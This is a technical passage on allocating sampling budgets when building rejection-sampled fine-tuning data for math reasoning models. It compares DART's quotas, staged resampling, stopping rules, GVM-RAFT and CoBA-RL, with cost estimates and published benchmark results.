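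## Setting a quota of correct answers for each problem

Under equal sampling, the developer decides how many answers the model writes for each problem, and the pass rate determines how many of them enter the training set. A developer can instead fix the number of correct answers kept for each problem and let the number sampled vary. In 2024, Tong and colleagues used this idea in a method called difficulty-aware rejection tuning (DART) and compared it with equal sampling on four base models. DART clearly helped two of the models and made little difference to the other two, and it needed many times more sampling.

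### Two rules for the quota

DART gives each problem a *quota*, a target number of kept answers, and samples until the problem reaches it. The *Uniform* version gives every problem the same quota, $k_u$. The *Prop2Diff* version makes the quota proportional to the problem's fail rate, so problems that the model almost never solves get close to the maximum quota, $k_p$.

1. For Prop2Diff, estimate each problem's fail rate $f$ from a batch of draws. Uniform doesn't need this step.
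2. Set the quota to $k_u$ under Uniform, or to $k_p f$, rounded up, under Prop2Diff.
3. Draw answers to each problem until the accepted ones reach the quota or the draws reach a *draw limit*.
4. Keep every accepted answer up to the quota, even for problems that fell short, and fine-tune on the result as usual.

Rounding up in step 2 keeps very easy problems in the dataset. With $k_p=192$, a problem that the model fails once in 500 draws has a quota of 0.4, which rounds up to one answer. If the model never fails a problem, the formula gives zero, so the code also needs an explicit minimum of one.

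Tong and colleagues applied both rules to the roughly 15,000 training problems in MATH and GSM8K. They set $k_u=40$ and $k_p=192$, which gave two datasets of about 590,000 answers each, and added the original human-written solutions to both. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL generated all the sampled answers, with at most 2,048 tokens per answer and an unusually high temperature of 1.6. The researchers had tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 and found that higher ones covered the problems faster and gave more varied answers. Above 1.0 the speed hardly changed, and at 1.7 and above the output became nonsense.

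The mean number of kept answers per problem shows how differently the two rules treat easy and hard problems:

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 39.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 37.1 |
| Prop2Diff | 8.5 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 79.6 | 107.1 |

Uniform removes nearly all the skew, but Level 5 problems still have 7% fewer answers than Level 1 problems because some of them hit the draw limit. Prop2Diff reverses the skew, giving a Level 5 problem over seven times as many answers as a Level 1 problem. Both datasets cover 99.1% of the Level 5 problems, compared with 62.9% under equal sampling.

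The choice of quota also changes the training objective. For a model's first training step on its own samples, Uniform weights each problem by $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate, which corresponds to maximising $\log p$. Prop2Diff multiplies that weight by the fail rate, which gives $(1-p)/p$ and corresponds to maximising $\log p-p$. At a pass rate of 0.01, this lowers the weight only from 100 to 99, but at 0.9 it lowers it from 1.1 to 0.11. Compared with Uniform, Prop2Diff therefore mainly reduces the weight of problems the model already usually solves. This analysis is only a rough guide to DART's results, because the models in the experiments were trained on another model's answers.

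### What a quota costs

Since one accepted answer takes $1/p$ draws on average, a quota of $k$ answers takes

$$\text{expected draws}=\frac{k}{p}.$$

For the three groups in the 300-problem example, DART's settings give the following numbers per problem:

| Pass rate | Uniform quota | Expected draws | Prop2Diff quota | Expected draws | Kept within 2,048 draws, Uniform | Kept within 2,048 draws, Prop2Diff |
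|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 44 | 20 | 22 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 133 | 135 | 450 | 40 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 4,000 | 191 | 19,100 | about 20 | about 20 |

Without a draw limit, Uniform needs about 418,000 draws to collect 12,000 answers, and 96% of those draws go to the hard third of the problems. Equal sampling would collect as many answers from about 30,000 draws. Prop2Diff would need nearly two million draws, partly because a $k_p$ of 192 produces a larger dataset. Lowering $k_p$ to 67 would make the dataset about the same size as Uniform's, but Prop2Diff would still need around 690,000 draws.

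A limit of 2,048 draws per problem roughly halves the amount of sampling Uniform needs in this example. Each hard problem ends up with about 20 correct answers instead of 40, and the hard group makes up 20% of the dataset instead of a third. In general, a problem needs a pass rate of at least 2% to yield 40 correct answers on average within 2,048 draws. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it would yield two on average, with a 13% chance of yielding none.

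The same limit distorts Prop2Diff much more. The hard problems again get about 20 answers each, no more than the easy ones, while the medium-difficulty problems reach their full quota of 135. The medium third then makes up 77% of the dataset. A developer who combines a large quota for hard problems with a low draw limit will therefore get a dataset that favours medium problems. Developers can check for this by counting the kept answers at each difficulty level after sampling, because the quotas are only targets.

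Tong and colleagues found that under Uniform, a limit of 2,048 draws per problem let over 90% of the problems reach their quota and took about five million draws in total. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 to reach the same share, and over 15 million draws. Most of this sampling probably went to problems that never reached their quota. If 10% of the 15,000 problems hit the limit of 2,048, they would account for about three million of Uniform's five million draws.

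The actual project used far more, about 150 million draws and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU. Two choices help explain the difference. Tong and colleagues filled the quota for over 95% of the problems, and the last few percentage points take the most draws. They also aimed for 192 correct answers to every problem, far more than most quotas required, to have a large pool to select from. The pools they released hold about 4.35 million answers, or one for every 34 draws, and each training set uses less than a seventh of them.

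For comparison, one pass of training over the finished dataset takes an 8-billion-parameter model 24 GPU-hours. The sampling therefore took as much GPU time as 160 such passes. Tong and colleagues argue that the sampling only has to be done once, since anyone can train on the released data. That holds for a public dataset, but a developer who samples from a new model in every round has to repeat the work each time. They also suggest that filling the quota for only 85% or 90% of the problems might work nearly as well, but leave this for future work. At their reported speed of 35,000 draws per GPU-hour, the five-million-draw version of Uniform would take about six GPU-days.

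Problems with wrong reference answers can waste a large part of the sampling budget, because sampling on them continues until it reaches the draw limit. Tong and colleagues corrected some wrong labels in GSM8K for this project, but their published command for reproducing Uniform sets no draw limit, and they instruct the user to stop the job by hand.

The number of draws also depends heavily on the collection of problems. For 1,000 problems with the spread of pass rates that *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found on DeepMath, the 400 easy problems would need about 17,000 draws in total to reach a quota of 40 correct answers each. If the hardest 180 all ran to a limit of 2,048 draws each, they would use about 369,000 draws and might still yield very few correct answers.

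### The comparison with equal sampling

To test the quotas, Tong and colleagues trained four base models on three datasets, built with equal sampling, Uniform and Prop2Diff. Each dataset had about 590,000 answers generated by DeepSeekMath-7B-RL. The team tested the trained models on MATH, GSM8K and four other mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from school exercises to olympiad problems. The scores below are percentages, in the order equal sampling / Uniform / Prop2Diff.

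| Base model | MATH | GSM8K | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 / 45.3 / 46.6 | 81.7 / 82.5 / 81.1 | 35.2 / 38.7 / 39.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 / 43.5 / 45.5 | 82.3 / 82.6 / 81.1 | 34.3 / 37.4 / 38.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 / 52.9 / 53.6 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 86.8 | 48.3 / 49.2 / 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 / 54.9 / 56.1 | 90.3 / 90.4 / 89.6 | 48.5 / 49.1 / 49.3 |

The two smaller general-purpose models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, gained about five to seven points on MATH and also improved on the four benchmarks whose problems appear in none of the training sets. On GSM8K, where there was little skew to correct, Uniform made almost no difference. Prop2Diff lowered the GSM8K scores of all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 points, which fits with how little weight it gives easy problems.

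DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B gained only about one point on average. For DeepSeekMath-7B, almost all of Uniform's gain comes from one of the six benchmarks, TheoremQA, where the score rose from 27.2 to 32.5. The mean change on the other five is less than 0.1 points, with a loss of 1.8 on college mathematics and a gain of 2.2 on olympiad problems. TheoremQA has 800 problems and the olympiad set has 675, so each score there has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points from the choice of test problems alone. Tong and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the training runs was too expensive. The MATH gains on the smaller models are probably too large to be noise, but gains of about one point could be noise.

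Prop2Diff's advantage over Uniform is also small. Tong and colleagues describe the Prop2Diff dataset as usually, but not necessarily, about one point better. Across the six benchmarks, the advantage averages 1.0 to 1.4 points for the smaller models and 0.2 for the other two. Uniform gets at least two thirds of Prop2Diff's average gain on the smaller models with about a third of the draws, and it doesn't lower the GSM8K score. Uniform is therefore the better rule to try first, unless the developer cares mainly about hard problems and has enough compute for the extra sampling.

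The published MATH scores are broken down by subject rather than difficulty, so it isn't clear at which difficulty the gains occurred. With Llama3-8B, Prop2Diff raised the geometry score from 29.0 to 39.9 and intermediate algebra from 20.4 to 26.1. Prealgebra, the model's second-best subject, rose from 57.8 to 62.9 with Prop2Diff and to 65.7 with Uniform. The gains were therefore not confined to the model's weakest subjects.

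### Why the stronger models gained less

Tong and colleagues suggest that DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B were pretrained on so much mathematics that they had little left to learn from the MATH and GSM8K problems. If so, new problems would help these models more than new answers to the existing problems.

One of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained models on increasing numbers of answers to MATH problems, from a few thousand to nearly a million. DeepSeekMath-7B scored above 50% after only a few thousand and gained about three more points over the whole range, whichever sampling rule they used. Mistral-7B gained over 20 points. DeepSeekMath-7B evidently had little left to gain from this data.

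But the limit in this experiment could have been the answers rather than the problems. All the answers came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which scores 53.1 on MATH and averages 49.3 over the six benchmarks. After DART training, DeepSeekMath-7B averages 49.2 or 49.4 and Llama3-70B averages 49.1 or 49.3. Both models may have stopped improving because they had caught up with the model that generated their training data. Llama3-70B reached 56.1 on MATH, so that model's performance isn't a hard ceiling, but the close match in averages makes this explanation at least as plausible as a limit set by the problems. A developer could separate the two explanations by adding new problems with the same sampler or by using a stronger sampler on the same problems, but the DART experiments did neither.

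### One answer or many

Filling a quota of 40 correct answers per problem takes a lot of compute. Tong and colleagues tested whether one answer per problem would be enough for the easiest and hardest problems.

DART-Math compared Prop2Diff with and without its minimum of one answer per easy problem. When the dataset was small, the minimum improved the GSM8K score by about eight points. The difference shrank as the dataset grew, because most easy problems then had an answer even without the minimum. The effect is surprisingly large, since human-written solutions were also available for training. The paper's explanation is that human solutions are less detailed and less useful than model-written ones.

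Adding one correct answer to the equal-sampling dataset for each hard problem that had none hardly helped on MATH. The researchers conclude that complex problems need more training examples than easy ones.

The second result shows that coverage alone doesn't explain DART's gains, since adding answers for the missing problems produced less than half of the benefit. But those answers were a tiny part of the training data. With the settings Tong and colleagues used for the main comparison, about 1,100 MATH problems would have needed an added answer, in a dataset of 590,000 examples. The result therefore doesn't show how many answers a hard problem needs. It could be 40, or five might do nearly as well. The difference matters to a developer on a small budget because, with a pass rate of 0.01, a quota of five takes about 500 draws, while a quota of 40 takes about 4,000.

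### What else changed along with the quotas

The three training sets in the main comparison contain the same number of answers but took very different amounts of sampling. According to Tong and colleagues, the equal-sampling baseline used 52 draws per problem, or about 780,000 in total, which is roughly 22 GPU-hours at their reported speed. Of the versions of Uniform they analyzed, even the one with the fewest draws took over six times as many, and Prop2Diff took about 20 times as many. The main comparison therefore doesn't show what equal sampling would achieve with five million draws, which a developer with a fixed amount of sampling needs to know. The experiment with growing datasets partly answers this, because equal sampling stayed behind DART on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B up to nearly a million answers. More data of the same kind didn't close the gap in that range.

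Compared with equal sampling, Uniform also changes both coverage and proportions. It brings back missing problems and gives more answers to hard problems that already had some. The one-answer experiment tests only the first change. No experiment in the DART paper tests the second alone by giving extra answers only to the hard problems that equal sampling had covered. This test would be easy to run because the released pool already contains the answers.

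The quotas also changed the balance between the two problem collections. Judging from the Prop2Diff quotas, the sampler solved GSM8K problems about 96% of the time, so with 52 draws per problem, GSM8K answers would have made up over 60% of the equal-sampling dataset. They make up half of the Uniform dataset and only 11% of the Prop2Diff dataset. The number of answers to MATH problems rises from about 220,000 under equal sampling to 525,000 under Prop2Diff. Some of the improvement on MATH in the main comparison may come from training on more MATH and less GSM8K. This can't explain all of it, because DART also did better on the two smaller models when all the data came from MATH.

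Finally, an equal number of answers doesn't always mean an equal amount of training. Harder problems usually need longer answers, and the training code packed several short answers into each block of 4,096 tokens. A dataset with longer answers fills more blocks, so the model takes more update steps in each pass over the data. Tong and colleagues don't report the total number of tokens in each dataset. A repeat of the comparison should match the datasets by tokens as well as by answers, because later experiments suggest that length has a large effect of its own.

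### Quotas and long reasoning

DART limited answers to 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models now write much longer answers, trying several approaches and checking their work, and developers often fine-tune other models on these answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 raise doubts about whether problem difficulty matters as much in this kind of fine-tuning.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B on only 50 long answers from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They sorted competition problems by the reasoning model's pass rate over 512 draws. They then built an easy, a medium and a hard training set, each with ten problems and five correct answers per problem, and kept the average length about the same. On 256 competition problems, the resulting models had these scores:

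| Pass rate of the training problems | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 21.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 21.0% | 34.4% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 19.4% | 35.9% |

Training on hard problems gave the lowest average accuracy but the highest majority-vote accuracy, and all the differences are small for a test of this size. Du and colleagues conclude that difficulty alone has no significant effect. They also found that training on 50 problems with one answer each did no better than ten problems with five each.

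This result doesn't directly contradict DART. Fifty examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and Du and colleagues interpret the improvement as a change in problem-solving style. A model could learn a style equally well from easy and hard problems and still need many hard problems to learn new techniques. Even their "easy" problems were at the level of national competitions, so the experiment covers only the upper end of DART's difficulty range.

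Other experiments with harder training data give mixed results. In *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on hard problems worked better than fine-tuning on easy ones, but the largest gains were on easy test problems. *Empowering Lightweight MLLMs with Reasoning via Long CoT SFT* (2025) fine-tuned a small model that handles both images and text. The model reached 29.4% after training on the hard subset, 27.6% after the medium one and 27.8% after the easy one. *BeyondBench* (2025) used algorithmic puzzles, the hardest of which have no known efficient solution method. Shifting the training data towards hard puzzles improved results on them by only 2.62% and worsened results on the easy and medium ones, which suggests that a strong shift can do more harm than good.

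Length may explain part of the benefit that developers attribute to difficulty. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a training set of single difficult problems with one that joined two independent problems into each longer task. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, after training on either set. Du and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the problems the same and varied only the length of the answers. Average accuracy rose from 19.7% with answers of about 2,000 tokens to 23.3% with 6,000, then fell to 22.3% with 8,000. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that found the same rise and fall, and in which the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

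If the benefit comes from longer answers, Prop2Diff could improve a model simply because hard problems have longer answers. A developer could then get some of that benefit with much less compute by keeping the longer correct answers to moderately difficult problems. Training sets matched for length, like those Du and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain does not depend on length.

Some results suggest that the answers may not need to be correct at all. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained on a teacher's long reasoning performed comparably whether the teacher's final answers were right or wrong. The result held for more than one teacher and on newer test sets. Du and colleagues found the same with their 50 examples, where training on incorrect answers gave 21.2% and training on correct ones gave 19.3%. If this held generally, a quota of 40 answers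 would take 40 draws at any pass rate, instead of 4,000 for a hard problem. But in both cases the training data came from a separate teacher that already reasoned at length. A model that trains on its own answers over several rounds has no such teacher, and the filter may be its only source of information about which reasoning works, so it would be risky to drop the verifier there based on these results.

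Long reasoning increases the computation needed to fill a quota on hard problems. Forty correct answers at a pass rate of 0.01 take about 4,000 draws, which is at most eight million tokens under DART's length limit but 32 million if each draw averages 8,000 tokens. Recent methods try to reduce this computation. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives harder problems more draws in stages. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) presents an unrelated method, also called DART, that returns to uncertain steps in rejected answers and tries alternatives from there, with the reference answer as a guide. On 6,200 DeepMath problems where the model's single most likely answer was wrong, it solved 37% more problems than independent draws and used 30% less computation per accepted answer. This saving is useful but small next to the hundredfold difference in draws between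 a pass rate of 1 and a pass rate of 0.01.

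## Dividing a limited sampling budget among problems

A developer with only eight or ten draws per problem, too few to fill every quota, can still reduce the skew by discarding surplus answers to easy problems or by moving draws from easy problems to hard ones. The gain from moving draws is limited, though. Eight draws for each of the 300 example problems come to 2,400. Dividing them equally produces about eight correct answers to hard problems, and using them all on hard problems would produce about 24.

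### Rebalancing the answers already collected

The correction that takes the least compute uses only the answers already drawn. One option is to cap the number of correct answers kept per problem, as Singh and colleagues did at ten. With their 32 draws per MATH problem, the cap mainly affects problems with a pass rate above about 31%, since the rest average fewer than ten correct answers. If the 300 example problems had 32 draws each, this cap would cut the easy group from 2,880 answers to 1,000 and keep all 32 hard answers. The hard group's share would rise only from 0.8% to 1.7%.

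A lower cap balances the dataset better but makes it much smaller. With a cap of one, the hard share in the same example would be about 12%, but only about 230 of the roughly 3,900 answers would remain. For the software tasks in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, a cap of one leaves 36 of the 172 successful attempts. The paper compares caps by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and testing it on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real bug reports. Because the training sets differ almost fivefold in size, the comparison can't show how much balance matters at a fixed size.

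A developer who starts from a target dataset size doesn't have to choose a cap. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, had 787,000 distinct answers to 6,978 MATH problems, an average of 113 each, with far more for easy problems than for hard ones. Their "fair" method takes one unused answer from each problem in turn until the dataset is large enough. Problems with few answers contribute all of them, and the others contribute roughly equal numbers. They report that models trained on this selection did better than those trained on answers picked at random from the whole collection, which preserves the skew toward easy problems.

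That result depended on a large pool: they had drawn 896 answers per MATH problem, half of them with a partly masked solution as a hint. Even without hints, 896 draws would yield about nine correct answers at a pass rate of 0.01, roughly the number per problem in one of their selections, which had 64,000 answers. With only eight draws per problem, the same method would have no correct answers to select for most of the hard problems.

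The third way to rebalance is to keep every accepted answer and reweight the loss so that each problem has the same total weight. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* does this by averaging the gradient over each problem's accepted answers before averaging over problems. Its main comparison changes the sampling rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging.

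In the 300-problem example with eight draws each, equal weights would raise the hard group's share of the training signal from 0.8% to about 3.8%. Reweighting also keeps the variety among answers to easy problems, which a cap discards. A cap reduces training compute, since the model has fewer answers to process.

### Resampling only the unsolved problems

The simplest way to cover problems that have no correct answer yet is to sample more answers for those problems only. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* does this in three stages. It samples two answers to every problem, then ten more for each problem without a correct answer, then 100 more for each problem that still has none.

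On the 300 example problems, the three stages would take about 11,100 draws, over 80% of them in the last stage. Equal sampling with the same total would give each problem 37 draws.

| Method, about 11,100 draws | Easy answers | Middling answers | Hard answers | Hard problems with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 3,325 | 1,108 | 37 | 31 |
| Stages of 2, 10 and 100 draws | 189 | 249 | 100 | 68 |

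Staging more than doubles the number of hard problems covered and raises the share of answers that come from hard problems from under 1% to 19%. Most of the extra draws are taken from the easy group, which uses about 210 draws in total instead of 3,700.

The number of correct answers a problem gets depends partly on luck. About half of the middling problems get none in their first two draws. They receive ten more draws and finish with three or more correct answers on average, while the luckier half stop with one or two. A hard problem that gets a correct answer on its first draw may also stay at one. The developer can even this out afterwards with a cap or equal weights.

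The experiments in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* don't isolate the benefit of staging, because none of them uses equal sampling with the same number of draws for comparison. They vary whether the training set includes the staged data, whether it also includes longer self-correcting answers, and whether labels in the prompts mark the two kinds.

The closest comparison in the paper is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on the staged data alone. It scored 74.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, against 74.2% before this fine-tuning. On AIME24, its score rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, a gain of one problem out of 30. On AMC23, another competition set, it fell from 50.0% to 42.5%, a loss of three problems out of 40. The staged data therefore did little by itself for a model that had already been trained extensively, and an equal-sampling version might have done about as well.

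### Stopping when a problem has enough answers

Staged resampling is a stopping rule with a quota of one, which the developer checks after 2, 12 and 112 draws. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, check more often and allow other stopping conditions. They designed the method for reinforcement learning, but its sampling procedure would work for filtered fine-tuning as well:

1. Put every problem in an active pool.
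2. Draw a fixed number of answers to each active problem and check them.
3. Remove the problems that meet the stopping condition.
4. Repeat until the pool is empty or the rounds of sampling run out.

The experiments tested two stopping conditions. Under the positive rule, sampling stops for a problem once it has at least one correct answer. Under the balanced rule, sampling stops once the problem has several correct and several incorrect answers, which was two of each in these experiments. Both rules allowed up to 32 draws per problem. Each problem then contributed four answers to training, half of them correct where possible.

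The positive rule suits filtered fine-tuning because the filter discards incorrect answers. At a pass rate of 0.9, collecting two incorrect answers takes about 20 draws on average, while collecting two correct ones takes just over two. The balanced rule would therefore use much of the budget on easy problems, collecting answers that the developer then deletes. Reinforcement learning can use those answers because it also lowers the probability of mistakes.

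The scores below are weighted average percentages over four sets of mathematics benchmarks. The baseline is GRPO with four draws per problem. "Hard" means training only on problems with one or two correct answers in 16 earlier draws.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Positive rule | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3 | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hard | 41.9 | 44.6 | 45.5 |
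| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard | 51.3 | 52.8 | 53.9 |

The positive rule gained less than one point on the standard problems for either model, and 1.5 to 2.7 points on the hard ones, where four draws often contain no correct answer. But training on only the hard problems gave lower averages under every rule, so the larger gain isn't a reason to drop the easier problems.

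The comparison also favours adaptive sampling because every run had 600 updates, however long they took. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an update took 102 seconds under GRPO, 228 under the positive rule and 290 under the balanced rule. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the times were 236, 333 and 375 seconds. A baseline with the same total computing time would show whether the stopping rule is better than drawing more answers for every problem.

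To make the positive rule more useful for building a dataset, the developer can raise the quota from one correct answer to two or more and discard any surplus from the last round of sampling. The rounds also have to be small compared with the budget. With 2,400 draws for 300 problems, a first round of eight draws each would use the whole budget before any problem could leave the pool. Taking one or two draws per problem in each round would avoid this, but would require more passes through the generation software.

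Stopping at the second correct answer doesn't by itself favour any type of solution, since each accepted draw is still a random sample from the model's correct answers. But if the draws run in parallel and the software stops as soon as two correct answers have come in, short answers have an advantage because they finish first. Waiting for the whole round to finish and then choosing at random among the correct answers removes this advantage.

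### Allocating draws by expected benefit

A stopping rule treats all problems alike until they reach the quota. A more elaborate method estimates how much another sample for each problem would help training and allocates the budget accordingly. GVM-RAFT, from *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, measures this benefit as a reduction in gradient variance.

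Suppose every problem is to have equal weight in training. A problem's gradient is then an average over its accepted answers, and the average is noisy if there are only a few of them. With $n_i$ draws and a pass rate of $p_i$, problem $i$ has $p_i n_i$ accepted answers on average. If $G_i$ is the typical size of the gradient from one of them, the paper bounds the total variance by

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i n_i}.$$

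For a fixed total number of draws, this sum is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. When the gradients are equally large, harder problems get more draws but still yield fewer correct answers, because the expected number of correct answers is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 then yields about 9.5 times as many correct answers as one with a pass rate of 0.01, compared with 90 times as many if both get the same number of draws.

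Taken literally, the formula would spend almost everything on problems with a pass rate close to zero, including those with a wrong reference answer. The paper therefore adds a penalty, which changes the allocation to

$$n_i\propto\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i+\alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}},\qquad \alpha=0.001,\quad \beta=2.$$

With equal gradients, the relative number of draws is as follows:

| Pass rate | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
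|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 1.0 |

The allocation gives the most draws to problems with a pass rate of about 3%. A problem at 1% gets no more draws than one at 10%, and a problem at 0.1% gets about as many as one the model always solves. Using measured gradients moves this peak somewhat. Summing gradients over the whole answer, instead of averaging them by length, shifted more of the draws to problems with low pass rates.

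In practice, the pass rates have to be estimated from a preliminary batch of draws. If all of a problem's preliminary draws fail, its estimated pass rate is zero and the formula assigns it no further draws. In the example, this would happen to about 92 of the 100 hard problems after eight preliminary draws, and to about 72 after 32 draws. The researchers found that larger preliminary batches moved the budget towards harder problems, probably because more of those problems had at least one success, but the model didn't learn noticeably faster as a result.

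GVM-RAFT is the adaptive method most relevant to filtered fine-tuning, because its main version trains only on accepted answers. It builds on RAFT++, which frequently draws new samples and limits how much each update can change the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new sample allocation raised the average score over five benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%. Nearly half of that gain came from AMC23, which has 40 problems, and the score on AIME24 fell slightly. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 49.06% to 49.13%.

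The paper also reports that the smaller model learned two to four times faster, measured in updates rather than samples. Each update needs about twice as much sampling, because the preliminary batch was as large as the main one and, as Xiong and colleagues point out, GVM-RAFT discards those samples after estimating the pass rates. A twofold speedup in updates therefore saves no sampling, and a fourfold speedup saves about half. Keeping the correct answers from the preliminary batch would offset some of the extra sampling.

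CoBA-RL, a reinforcement-learning method, uses a different measure of benefit that changes as the model improves. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBA-RL*, define the value of $B$ draws on a problem with pass rate $p$ as

$$V(B,p)=\left(1-e^{-B\,p(1-p)/\tau}\right)\times\mathrm{Beta}(p;\alpha_t,\beta_t).$$

The first factor rises with the number of draws and then levels off, at a speed set by $\tau$. It contains $p(1-p)$ because GRPO learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem, and a problem the model always solves or always fails offers no contrast. The second factor peaks at high pass rates when the model has recently been failing often, and the peak moves towards harder problems as the model improves. Every problem starts with two draws. The software then assigns the remaining draws one at a time, each to the problem where it adds the most value,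 up to 128 per problem. This gives the best total because each further draw on a problem adds less than the one before. The allocation took 0.12 seconds for 512 problems and 8,192 draws.

This formula doesn't necessarily put the hardest problems first either. While $B$ is small compared with $\tau$, the value of another draw is roughly proportional to $p^{\alpha_t}(1-p)^{\beta_t}$, which is highest at $p=\alpha_t/(\alpha_t+\beta_t)$. One of the fixed settings that Yao and colleagues tested, $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=10.5$, was meant to favour hard problems. Even with that setting, the value peaks at a pass rate of 12.5%, and an early draw is worth about four times as much at a pass rate of 30% as at 1%.

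Filtered fine-tuning doesn't need wrong answers for contrast, so $p(1-p)$ is the wrong measure for it. A similar conclusion still holds if the aim is to cover as many problems as possible. Another draw on an unsolved problem succeeds with probability $p$, so draws on the easier unsolved problems are the most likely to cover a new one. A positive stopping rule divides the budget without estimating $p$, because easy problems soon leave the pool and the remaining draws go to the hard ones.

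Yao and colleagues tested CoBA-RL on four models and report average gains over GRPO of 3.8 to 4.7 points. It also beat their reimplementation of Knapsack-RL, an earlier method with a fixed value function, by 1.1 to 3.2 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoBA-RL scored 45.5% with half the draws, while GRPO scored 42.8% with the full number. This model initially solved some training problems at least once but in at most a fifth of its attempts. After CoBA-RL training, it solved 37% of these on every attempt, compared with 17% after GRPO. For problems it had initially never solved, the figures were 8.7% and 4.1%.

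It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the allocation. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO averaged 42.2% and the full method 46.8%. A fixed setting that favoured hard problems averaged 45.2%, and one that favoured easy problems averaged 44.2%. Since even favouring easy problems gained two points over GRPO, something other than the allocation is probably helping. One candidate is a looser limit on the size of updates, which the paper mentions for CoBA-RL and Knapsack-RL but not for GRPO. How the preference changes during training also seems to matter, since starting with hard problems and moving to easy ones averaged only 44.5%.

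Xiong and colleagues also tried a more complex version of their method, which estimated pass rates in every round of sampling and divided the draws accordingly. They dropped it because it showed no clear advantage over the simple stopping rule.

### The same 2,400 draws under each rule

The 300-problem example shows what each method can do with a small budget. The stopping rules use one draw per active problem per round. The figures for GVM-RAFT assume equal gradients and known pass rates, so they exclude the compute needed to estimate the pass rates. The staged method has only about 320 draws left for its third stage, or three to four per unsolved problem.

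| Rule | Draws per easy / middling / hard problem | Kept answers, easy / middling / hard | Hard share of answers | Hard problems with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 8 / 8 / 8 | 720 / 240 / 8 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Equal sampling, then a cap of two | 8 / 8 / 8 | 200 / 169 / 8 | 2.1% | 8 |
| Stop at four correct answers | 4.4 / 9.4 / 10 | 400 / 282 / 10 | 1.5% | 10 |
| Stop at two correct answers | 2.2 / 6.7 / 15 | 200 / 200 / 15 | 3.6% | 14 |
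| Stop at one correct answer | 1.1 / 3.3 / 20 | 100 / 100 / 20 | 8.9% | 20 |
| Stages of 2 and 10 draws, then the remainder | 2.1 / 7.0 / 15 | 189 / 208 / 15 | 3.6% | 14 |
| GVM-RAFT without the penalty | 2.0 / 3.4 / 19 | 177 / 102 / 19 | 6.3% | 17 |
| GVM-RAFT with the penalty | 4.3 / 7.4 / 12 | 387 / 222 / 12 | 2.0% | 12 |

Stopping at two correct answers per problem uses about 220 draws on the easy problems and 670 on the middling ones, leaving about 1,510, or 15 for each hard problem. The number of correct answers to hard problems nearly doubles, from eight to 15, and their share of the dataset rises from 0.8% to 3.6%. The dataset shrinks from 968 answers to 415, almost entirely because the easy group falls from 720 to 200, and this accounts for somewhat more of the rise in share than the new hard answers do. A developer who looked only at the hard share could therefore overestimate how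 much data the model has to learn from.

Lower quotas leave more draws for hard problems but yield fewer solutions to each of the others. No experiment described here compares quotas of one, two and four on the same small budget. A reasonable starting point is to stop sampling each problem after two correct answers and weight all problems equally in training, which would bring the hard group's share of the signal to about 6.6%. This requires no pass-rate estimates and no more draws than equal sampling.

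The gain in test scores may still be small. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, adding one correct answer for each missing hard problem hardly improved MATH scores. Here, even the best rule adds an answer for only about 12 more problems than equal sampling. Every rule leaves at least 80 of the 100 hard problems without an answer. Covering half of the hard problems would take about 69 draws for each hard problem, which in total is nearly three times the whole budget.

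## What to do with problems the model never solves

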